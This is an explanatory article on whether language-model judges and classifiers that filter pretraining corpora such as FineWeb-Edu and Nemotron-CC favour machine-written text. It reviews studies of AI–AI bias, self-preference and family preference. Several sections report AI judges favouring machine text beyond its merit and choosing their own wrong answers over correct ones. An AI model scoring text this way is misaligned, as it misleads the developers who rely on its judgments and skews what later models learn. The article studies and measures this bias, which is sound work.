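# Do language-model scorers favour machine-written text when they annotate training corpora?

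## How language models score and rewrite training text

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it on trillions of words of text to predict each next word from the words before it. This text is the pretraining corpus. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and corpora have grown quickly. Meta trained one generation of its Llama models on 2 trillion tokens and the next on 15 trillion, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Recycling the Web*.

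Most of this text comes from the web. A few companies run their own crawlers, but builders of open corpora usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. They discard most of it, because crawled pages include menus and cookie notices, some pages are gibberish, and the same passage may appear at thousands of addresses. Training on such material can make a model worse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this is because most uses of the finished model do not involve text of that kind. But removing too much leaves a corpus too small to train on.

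For years, developers filtered training text mainly with rules. From 2024 on, the builders of the leading open corpora also used scorers. A scorer is any model that gives a document a score, which determines whether the document is kept. Most of the new scorers rely on a language model at some stage, so language models now have a large influence on what the next language models learn from. Whether scorers rate fluent, machine-like prose above human writing of the same content and quality depends a good deal on how developers build them.

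### From the crawl to FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb is a useful example because Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face documented every step of building it. They began with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. After a blocklist for adult sites, a filter for English and some rules against repetitive text, about 36 trillion tokens remained. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and further rules left 15 trillion. One of these rules drops a page if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in a punctuation mark, and another drops it if two thirds of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. These simple rules catch obvious faults. The team then made an educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, by scoring the remaining text, which cut it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, a reduction of more than nine tenths.

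The team drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot of early 2024 and had Llama 3 70B Instruct grade each of them. This is a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), tuned to follow instructions. A model that rates text against a written standard is called a language-model judge, and the standard is its rubric. Under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, the judge rates educational value from 0 to 5. It adds up points criterion by criterion, writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats and found that this additive one worked best. They aimed the rubric at school level to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

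The rubric's wording matters to the question of machine prose because it deliberately scores style as well as information. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even amid advertising. It can earn two points with disorganised material and an "incoherent writing style". For three it must be coherent, and the rubric offers the introductory section of a textbook as a comparison. Four points require "a clear and consistent writing style", and five require prose that is easy to follow. Accuracy is not among the criteria, and the prompt gives the judge only the text of the page, without its publisher or date. If a competent editor reorganised a muddled page of sound information without adding a fact, a judge that followed the rubric to the letter would have to raise the page's score, quite possibly from 2 to 3, which became the pass mark.

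Grading every page of FineWeb with the judge would have cost far too much. Developers therefore train a distilled classifier, a small and cheap model that reproduces the judge's scores, and run that over the whole corpus. The one for FineWeb-Edu rests on Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, give its size as 110 million parameters and its window as 512 tokens. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model as it was and fitted only a linear regression on top. If *e(d)* is the list of numbers for document *d*, the classifier's score is

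*s(d) = w · e(d) + b*,

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are chosen to bring *s(d)* close to the judge's score on 410,000 of the graded pages. They then rounded the result to a whole number from 0 to 5. The window has a consequence that is easy to overlook: the published code cuts off whatever exceeds it, so a long page gets its score from its first few hundred words.

Running this classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The judge has more than 600 times as many parameters. If compute grew only in proportion to size, the judge would have needed close to 4 million chip-hours, not counting the justifications it writes. For comparison, all the test models that the team trained while designing FineWeb took an estimated 80,000. Even a somewhat larger classifier needs a lot of compute at this scale. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) used a half-billion-parameter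 model, trained on labels from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to tag 23.6 billion documents with twelve kinds of label, including topic, reasoning depth and technical correctness. That took about 90,000 chip-hours, or a week on 512 chips.

The small model copies the judge's scores imperfectly. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82 per cent at a threshold of 3 (F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that were kept). The model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, compares the classifier's scores with the judge's for 46,867 pages held out of training. The judge gave 3 or more to 4,339 of them, and the classifier kept 2,679 of these, or 62 per cent. It also kept 834 pages that the judge had scored 2 or lower, which made up 24 per cent of everything it kept. Those counts give an F1 of about 68 per cent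 for the kept pages, and the reported 82 looks like an average of that figure and the F1 for rejected pages, which are much easier to classify. Most of the errors are of a single point, but near the threshold one point decides whether a page is kept, so a study of the judge alone cannot establish what the corpus will contain. Hugging Face also warns that at the higher scores the classifier may overfit to academic-looking text.

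A document must reach a threshold score to stay in the corpus. The team chose the threshold by training small models on text filtered at different scores and comparing them on standard tests. A threshold of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning, which gained from strict filtering, and others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. In a longer run on 350 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects, against 33 per cent for one trained on plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the two models scored 57 and 46 per cent. These gains help to explain why the method spread. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers have used similar classifiers.

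Some developers rank all pages and keep the top tenth instead of setting a fixed score threshold. This affects machine text in particular, because each rewritten page that enters the top tenth pushes another page out, whereas under a fixed threshold a page's selection depends only on its own score.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) rank pages with three classifiers in *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a corpus from NVIDIA. Two were trained on the same 460,000 FineWeb pages, with new grades from Mixtral 8x22B for one and from NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B for the other. NVIDIA has published the Mixtral-graded one as the *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*. The third, from the open corpus DCLM, was trained on instruction-style text and well-rated forum posts instead of a model's grades. Each classifier places a page in one of twenty ranks, and the highest of the three ranks counts. This produced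 the larger and more varied set of good pages that Su and colleagues wanted. But a page needs a high rank from only one classifier, so if any of the three is biased toward some style, the other two don't dilute that bias in the final score.

### Rewriting what the filters reject

Filters this strict leave developers short of text. Su and colleagues put the loss at around 90 per cent for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and Nguyen and colleagues put it at up to 99 per cent of the initial scrape in some pipelines. Training repeatedly on the surviving pages brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Developers have therefore turned to rewriters, language models that rephrase existing documents into new training text. Machine text is any text that a language model generates, including the output of rewriters. Organic text is text that developers collect and leave unaltered, though some of it may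 also be machine-generated if it comes from recent web pages.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, a method that later teams adapted. Maini and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, to paraphrase pages from C4, an older filtered web crawl, in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, in the "high-quality English" of Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, or as questions and answers. The rewriter is meant to change the style and keep the content, so it does not need much knowledge of its own. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when rewritten. They then mixed rewritten and original text in equal parts so that the trained model could still handle real users' typing errors.

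ReWire, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, rewrites pages that pass the rule-based filters but would fail the quality score. Llama 3.3 70B first identifies a page's purpose and what would serve it, then writes an improved version. The team scored all the rewrites with a new DCLM-style classifier, kept the top tenth, and added them to an equal amount of top-scoring organic text. About 82 per cent of the added text came from pages that the quality filter would otherwise have discarded. The pipeline therefore scores both the original pages and the rewrites, and the rewrites it keeps are those that best fit the classifier's criteria.

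Nemotron-CC also uses the scores to choose how to rewrite each page. Low-scoring pages went through the Wikipedia-style prompt of Maini and colleagues, to remove noise and errors. High-scoring pages went through that prompt and four more, which asked for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, the extracted knowledge, or a list of key facts. Su and colleagues first split documents into segments, because the rewriter tended to oversimplify longer inputs. Machine-written text makes up 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens. The rewriter was Mistral NeMo 12B, which belongs to the same family as Mixtral 8x22B, the judge used for one of the three classifiers. Su and colleagues describe their aim as a "learned flywheel", in which better data produce better models and "these improved LLMs will in turn improve our data" through better rewriting and scoring.

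Rewriting training text with language models is now common. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using rephrased text or gaining from it. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the trend. Rewriting also now takes little compute. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriters from 270 million to 27 billion parameters within one model family and found little gain beyond 1 billion. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, an open set of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

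### Four claims

The concern about this process rests on four linked claims, but one can be true without the next being true. The classifier's errors might obscure a judge's bias, and a classifier's bias would hardly change a corpus if few pages scored near the threshold.

1. Language-model judges score machine text above human text of equal worth. The difficulty is in "equal worth". A rewrite that removes a menu and mends broken sentences may have earned its extra point, and the FineWeb-Edu rubric would say that it had.

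2. Classifiers that developers train on a judge's grades, or on text that language models wrote, inherit the preference. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a Qwen model recast 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia style, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the means from NVIDIA's two classifiers rose by about 0.4. The difference between the average score of machine versions and that of human versions of the same content is the preference gap, and this experiment comes close to measuring it, with the reservation that raw web pages are noisier than careful human writing.

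3. Thresholds then tilt corpora toward machine text. In the same experiment roughly 5 to 7 per cent of pages, depending on the classifier, failed at a threshold of 3 in their original form and passed after the rewrite. That shows what a filter would admit if somebody supplied the rewrites. How much machine text real corpora have gained in this way is a separate matter of fact.

4. Rewriters that developers choose or train against the scores raise the scores without raising what the scores stand for, and more so when scorer and rewriter come from one model family. ReWire's top-tenth cut already selects rewrites by score, and some developers now train a rewriter for the job instead of prompting an existing one, as in *RePro* (2025). The shared Mistral parentage in Nemotron-CC makes the family effect a practical possibility, though it is no evidence that the effect occurred there.

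## When a preference for machine text is a bias and when it is deserved

When a judge scores a machine rewrite above the human original, the judge may be wrong or the rewrite may be better. The preference gap is the average of *s(m) − s(h)* over all pairs, where *h* and *m* are the human and machine versions of one document and *s* is the score. A gap of 0.3 on the FineWeb-Edu scale, for example, does not by itself show whether the machine versions deserve their higher scores.

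It helps to split each document's score into parts:

*s(d) = q(d) + u(d) + ε(d)*

Here *q(d)* is the score that the document deserves on the attribute the developer wants to capture. The term *u(d)* is whatever the scorer consistently adds or subtracts for features outside that attribute, such as polish in a score for factual accuracy. The last term, *ε(d)*, is noise: a judge that grades the same page twice may give it a 2 and then a 3. Subtracting the human version's score from the machine version's and averaging over all pairs gives

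*preference gap = merit + bias + noise*,

where merit is the average difference in *q* and bias is the average difference in *u*. Noise shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, and merit is no error at all. That leaves bias as the only fault, and nobody can read it off the scores, which contain only the sum. Researchers therefore need some independent way to pin down merit, and their experiments differ mainly in how they do this.

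The definition makes bias relative to a purpose. Under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, a judge that scores a page higher for its style is following instructions. If the developer wanted text that conveys knowledge, the rubric expressed that aim badly, and the corpus will lean towards polished prose even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. Showing that the judge itself is biased requires evidence that its scores depart from its instructions.

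### Hard cases

Suppose a garden shop's page has sound advice on pruning roses, surrounded by a menu, a discount banner and links to other products. A rewriter returns only the advice, in clean paragraphs, and the score rises from 1 to 3. Most of this rise is deserved for any sensible purpose, since a model trained on the original would also have to learn to predict the banner. But it comes from removing the clutter, and a simple program that deletes menus would produce it too. The fair comparison is between the rewrite and the original with its clutter removed. If the cleaned human page scores 2, only the rise from 2 to 3 might be bias. The rise that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured with their Wikipedia-style rewrites may mix the effects of cleaning and rewording.

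A preference gap can understate bias when a rewrite loses useful information. Suppose a page about a painkiller gives the dose and warns against use by children under twelve, and the rewrite reads better but omits the warning. The judge gives the original a 3 and the rewrite a 4. If the developer wants useful information, the rewrite deserves less than the original, perhaps a 2. Merit is then −1, so bias must be +2 to produce the gap of +1. A judge that grades pages one at a time is unlikely to catch the omission, because it does not see the original alongside the rewrite. The pair does not belong in the sample, since its two versions no longer share the same content. Anyone who measures a preference gap therefore has to check first how faithfully the rewrites keep the meaning, structure and length of their sources.

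A preference for a smooth summary over the rough first-hand account it came from is harder still to judge. For example, a beekeeper writes a rambling forum post about losing four hives in a wet spring, with the dates, what she fed the bees and a mistake that embarrasses her. A model condenses it into three paragraphs on bees and damp weather. On a score for usefulness in a school classroom, the summary may well deserve its higher mark. On a score for information that exists nowhere else, the post deserves more, because everything in the summary came from it and the summary leaves out most of its details. A developer who, like Maini and colleagues, wants the finished model to cope with people's actual writing has a further reason to keep the post. The scores could be identical under all these purposes, so whether the summary's higher mark is a bias depends on which purpose the developer had.

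### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias* (PNAS), held merit nearly constant by having judges choose between goods instead of texts. Both descriptions in a pair concerned the same product, paper or film, so a judge that considered only the thing described would have had no reason to favour either.

They collected 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote rival versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human listing to a list of features without sales talk, and the models wrote from the title and that list. For the papers, the models wrote an abstract from the rest of the paper. They were instructed to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise they wrote two to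 three times as much.

The same five models then judged every pair in both orders. An earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI AI Bias* (2024), gives the wording of two of the questions. For products, the judge had to recommend one to a client "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". For papers, it had to pick the one more appropriate for a literature review.

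A preference for the better pitch could still be sensible, since a careful listing may be a sign of a careful seller. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The assistants chose between the human versions and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The team treats their choices as an upper limit on what real quality could explain, and counts as bias only the amount by which the judges chose the machine version more often than the assistants did. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine version.

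| Machine version by | Item | Judges | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89 | 36 | +53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78 | 61 | +17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70 | 58 | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66 | 29 | +37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60 | 49 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56 | 57 | −1 |

People mostly preferred the human-written product listings, while the judges chose GPT-4's about nine times in ten, a very large excess over human preference. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the judges' preference for them looks deserved by this measure. There is no excess for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

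The evidence for the smaller differences is weak. The human baseline has only six people per item type, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The human assistants could also answer that they had no preference, which the model judges could not. The 2024 version includes those answers in the total for its human percentages, which lowers the share for machine text. For GPT-4's abstracts, 167 of 279 answers went to the machine version, or 60 per cent. Without the 24 undecided answers the share is 65 per cent, and for GPT-3.5's abstracts it rises from 46 to 53 per cent. If the journal figures are calculated the same way, excluding undecided answers should shrink the differences for papers by roughly five to seven points, but the differences for products would remain large. The film comparison is also a looser test. The models received only a title and a year and wrote from memory, so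 the two summaries of a film need not contain the same events.

Noise works in the opposite direction here, by hiding a preference. Many judges favour the first text, or the second, regardless of content. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit pulls the result towards 50 per cent. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80 per cent of the time and, in the remaining cases, picks the machine text nine times in ten. Overall, it would pick the machine text only 58 per cent of the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the published records of these tests and found that order alone decided a median of 40 per cent of the items in runs that logged position.

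In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that nobody told the judges who had written each text, so they may not have been recognising AI authorship at all. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that the judges may have reacted to regularities of style and carried the good impression over to the product, a halo effect. They still regard this as faulty reasoning, because the style of a listing is poor evidence about the goods. They are right under the definition above, because the bias term covers every feature outside the attribute, whether or not the judge can tell who wrote the text. The remedy depends on whether the cause is self-recognition, predictable wording or style, but the preference is a bias in each case.

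These results may carry over to corpus filtering, since some of the judges are the same or closely related. Mixtral 8x22B was also one of the judges used for Nemotron-CC. Llama 3 70B, the FineWeb-Edu judge, was tested only in the 2024 version. It chose GPT-4's listings 79 or 89 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt used to generate them, and GPT-4's abstracts 82 per cent of the time.

A filter's judge, however, grades one page at a time, and a choice rate does not convert into points on a scale. A judge that found every GPT-4 listing very slightly better would choose it every time, yet if it graded the listings separately on a scale of 0 to 5, the difference would usually disappear in rounding. The FineWeb-Edu rubric also rewards good prose, which the product question did not, so a larger part of any gap in its scores would count as merit. The product result is good evidence that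 this kind of bias exists in models that developers have used as scorers, but it does not show how large the bias is in a filter.

### Judges that prefer the better answer

More research assistants would not fully settle whether the preference is a bias, because the language models might see quality that people miss. Laurito and colleagues conceded in 2024 that language models might be "superhuman" shoppers. Testing that possibility requires questions with known correct answers.

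Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such questions to study self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above that of other writers beyond what quality warrants. Earlier researchers had found that judges favoured their own answers, large models most of all. But large models also give better answers, so their preference might be correct. In the study, eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 500 mathematics problems, the MMLU examination and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Each judge then compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, without names and in both orders. For the main measures, the team kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so they knew which answer should win.

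Much of the preference was deserved. Models that answered more questions correctly also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on MMLU. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to choose their own wrong answer over the right one.

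The figures of 97 and 86 per cent are compatible. Suppose the judge's own answer is right on 96 of 100 problems and the other answer is right on the remaining four. If the judge picks its own answer on all 96 and on 86 per cent of the four, about 96.5 per cent of its votes for itself are correct. It looks accurate because its own answer is usually right, but it has voted for itself almost every time and hardly discriminated between right and wrong answers. This matters for certifying a scorer, because one that always favoured machine text would pass the same test on a corpus where the machine version was usually better, and would fail on exactly those pages where the human version was better.

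An average can conceal errors in another way. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the net bias of a judge as

*bias = (1 − a) × I − a × (1 − L)*.

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the judge's own answer deserves to win, *I* is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to lose, and *L* is how often it does so when that answer deserves to win. For example, a judge's answer might be better in 80 of 100 cases, and the judge might vote for it in 72 of those and in 8 of the other 20. Its answers then get 80 votes, the number they deserve, so the formula gives a bias of zero. But 16 of the judge's votes are wrong, 8 for its own answer and 8 against it. The same can happen with a preference gap, so a gap that matches merit on average doesn't prove that a scorer treats individual pages correctly.

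Roytburg and colleagues have a further objection to the figure of 86 per cent. The problems a judge gets wrong are the hard ones, and on hard problems it may also judge badly whoever wrote the answers. Some of its votes for its own wrong answer may therefore come from confusion instead of favouritism. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by another model to the same problem, set against the same rival answer. If the judge likes the substitute just as much, its own authorship made no difference. Self-preference is then the average of

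*P(vote for own answer) − P(vote for substitute)*

over the problems on which both were equally wrong.

In a rerun of four earlier studies with this control, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54 per cent chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 34 per cent. That leaves 20 points of real self-preference, though from only 20 problems. On MMLU, 7 of the 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. On news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own inferior versions lower odds than the substitutes. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own errors less when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Under the stricter control, this held only for some models,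 and reasoning increased the Qwen judges' self-preference.

These studies are considerable evidence against self-preference in judges, but weaker evidence about whether judges favour machine text in general. The seven rivals in Chen and colleagues' comparisons were all language models, and Roytburg and colleagues' substitute answers also came from language models. If a judge overrated all machine text by the same amount, this would inflate its votes for both its own answer and the substitute, and subtracting one from the other would remove the effect. The control would then correctly show no self-preference, even though the judge still overrated machine text relative to human text. On open-ended tasks, other language models also decided which answer was better, and they might have the same preference.

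The data from Laurito and colleagues suggest that their judges' preference is of this shared kind. The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so Żatuchin could test whether each judge chose its own model's text more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general liking for machine text would predict. Over 21,828 choices, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five judges chose GPT-4's product listings between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for humans, so the product result is not an artefact just because self-preference mostly is. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and the question bears on that business, but the counts are public and anyone can redo the calculation.

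The objection does place the burden of proof on researchers who claim that a scorer overrates machine-written pages. The educational value of a web page has no answer key, as a mathematics problem does, so they need a substitute, such as human graders who apply the same rubric or pairs of pages that differ only in style. Testing whether the favoured text trains better models would answer the developer's practical question, but it could not show whether the scorer had followed its rubric.

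### Labels and unlabelled text

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) report a result that seems to point the other way. They took thirty passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different manners. GPT-4 wrote a rival to each passage, working from the plainest version of the story and a short instruction. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which passage better fitted a named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney. Some comparisons gave no authors' names, some gave the true names, and some swapped them. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by all 14, including their own. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the machine text.

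| Who chose | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's text | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| 14 models, text by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 |

The passages stayed the same when the labels were swapped, so any change in preference is bias. The bias favoured whatever carried a human name, by 34 points for the 13 models and 14 points for people. In the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials when the label was true and in 35 of 39 when it carried Queneau's name. The reasons they gave also changed. GPT-4's attempt at a text without the letter *e* used the letter nine times, and models were far more likely to choose it when it was labelled as human-written. The effect persisted when Haverals and Martin replaced the names with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

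None of this can happen in a filter like FineWeb-Edu's unless the document carries a label, because the judge receives only the text. Of the three conditions, only the one without labels resembles such a filter, and in it the models showed no preference for human writers. The 13 models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4, and the 14 leaned slightly towards machine text.

The even split counts more against the product result than the labels do. People chose GPT-4's passages more often than the models did, so Laurito and colleagues' measure would give a bias of about −6 points. The task probably explains much of the difference, because judges were asked how well a passage fitted a style, often a deliberately awkward one, and a taste for smooth prose doesn't help anyone recognise good Cockney. Results also varied widely between exercises. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version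 in 30 of 38 trials for science fiction but in only 1 of 39 for "Feminine", which is a gushing monologue in Wright's translation and a restrained report in GPT-4's. A rubric that compares a good page to a textbook introduction describes writing much closer to what models produce by default, so the gap would probably be larger there than in Queneau's exercises.

Labels could still sometimes reach a filter. Many web pages include a byline, and some include a notice that an AI system helped write them, which the judge receives with the rest of the text. If judges respond to such notices as they did to Haverals and Martin's labels, a machine-written page would score lower with a notice than without one.

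## What the scorers respond to: their own text, familiar text or a style

When a page has no byline or label, only its words can affect a judge's score. The judge may score machine text higher because it favours its own text, text by other models in its family, or machine text in general. A family is a set of models that one developer built with similar data and methods, such as Meta's Llama series. Researchers sometimes call all three preferences self-preference, but they would change a corpus in different ways. A judge has hardly ever written the web page it grades, so a preference for its own text would do little in a filter of organic text. A family preference matters when a developer uses a rewriter and a judge from the same family. A general preference would raise the scores of all machine text on the web.

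### Judges in rows, writers in columns

A researcher can separate these preferences by having several judges score text by several writers, including people. In the invented example below, models A and B come from different families and score three versions of the same documents.

| Judge | Human text | Text by A | Text by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Each judge scores the other model's text 0.4 higher than the human text, so the general preference is 0.4. Each scores its own text another 0.2 higher, which is the own-family extra. Someone who tested only judge A, on A's text and human text, would find a gap of 0.6 and might attribute it all to self-preference, even though A also scores the other model's text 0.4 above the human text. Determining how much of the 0.4 is due to better quality requires the quality controls that Laurito and colleagues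 and others used.

With one model per family, the table cannot show whether judge A gives the extra 0.2 only to its own text or also to text from its family. Testing this requires another model from A's family, such as a smaller one. If judge A gives that model's text 2.6, the extra applies to the family, and if it gives 2.4, the extra applies only to A's own text.

Differences in writing skill can also mislead. Suppose A writes better than B, and both judges therefore raise their scores for A's text by 0.3. Judge A now gives 2.9 to its own text and 2.4 to B's, and judge B gives 2.6 to its own and 2.7 to A's. Comparing each judge's two scores, along the rows, makes A look heavily biased towards its own text and B slightly biased against its own. But each judge still scores its own text 0.2 higher than the other judge does, as a comparison down the columns shows.

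Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found this error in their own data in *Who Judges Matters*. When they compared along the rows, the Qwen judges seemed to favour their own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judges not at all, and the apparent bias of the four families had a correlation of 0.95 with their general strength. When they compared down the columns, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points.

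For larger tables, researchers fit an equation with the same logic:

*score(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · [i = j]*

Here *i* is the writer and *j* the judge, μ is the overall average, *aᵢ* is how much judges in general favour writer *i*'s text, and *bⱼ* is how readily judge *j* favours any text. The last term adds γ only when the judge is also the writer. Żatuchin used this equation to look for own-model preference in the data of Laurito and colleagues.

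### Own text and self-recognition

In 2024 the leading explanation was that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used 1,000 news articles with human summaries from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised the same articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, in both orders, and chose either the better one or the one it had written.

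GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time. The models also favoured their own summaries more than quality alone can explain. If two models judged only on quality, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1, because they compare the same pairs. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, but in that comparison a general preference for machine text would add to any self-preference.

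To test whether recognition drives preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well the models recognised themselves. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles to identify which summary in each pair was their own. Both models then recognised their summaries more than 90 per cent of the time on the remaining articles. Across the trained models, self-preference rose nearly linearly with self-recognition, even when the test articles came from a different collection than the training articles. The team also checked whether the models preferred their own summaries because training had improved them. They found no improvement, as judges chose the trained models' new summaries slightly less often than the old ones.

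Panickssery and colleagues then trained other copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same linear relation between recognition and preference. The team counts this in favour of its hypothesis, since it suggests that the training itself did not create the pattern. But if recognition and preference are correlated even in models not trained on recognition, some third property may drive both, such as a general readiness to pick one kind of text with confidence. The team acknowledged that the correlation does not prove causation. Llama 2 changed its preference in 89 per cent of pairs when the order changed, so its answers contain little information about the text.

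Later results make recognition look like a minor factor. According to Żatuchin's survey, Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own output while nine marked it down. There is still some evidence of a link to recognition. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text. On a set of programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for texts that the judges correctly claimed as their own, where 1 would mean no self-preference. But a judge that tends to claim whatever it finds good would produce the same figure.

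The largest own-text effect in a table of judges and writers comes from Tan and colleagues (2024), who gave models a question with two passages, one retrieved by search and one written by a model. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the models' preference was about 15 points stronger for passages they had written themselves. Those passages contain the model's own answer to the question, so the effect could reflect a preference for either its wording or its answer. In Laurito and colleagues' comparisons, where both texts describe the same thing, the additional preference for a model's own text is small, and the design had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.4 points. Together with the control by Roytburg and colleagues, this makes recognition unlikely to be the main reason why judges favour machine text.

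### Family preference

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference without self-preference, because no judge saw its own output. They used a large and a small version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers by every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4 per cent. All four judges gave their own family more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 on average.

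The extra did not shrink when the team added verdicts from human annotators to control for quality, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Judges picked a different winner in 55 per cent of pairs when the order changed, and the team counted these as ties, which may have hidden part of the extra. But much of the average depends on one judge, Qwen, and it falls from 6.7 to 3.7 points without that judge. The table also has no human writer, so it can't show whether judges prefer machine-written text in general.

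Other studies find family effects of a few points but disagree about which families have them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored their relatives higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its smaller relative by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but the Qwen judge marked its relative down by 2.8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only related pair in Laurito and colleagues' data, favoured each other's text about 2 points less than the rest of the table would predict, although a single pair is weak evidence. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that also process images, 9 of the 12 scores that Qwen-based models gave their relatives were higher than expected. So a developer cannot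 assume that a judge favours its family, or rule it out, without testing that judge on that task.

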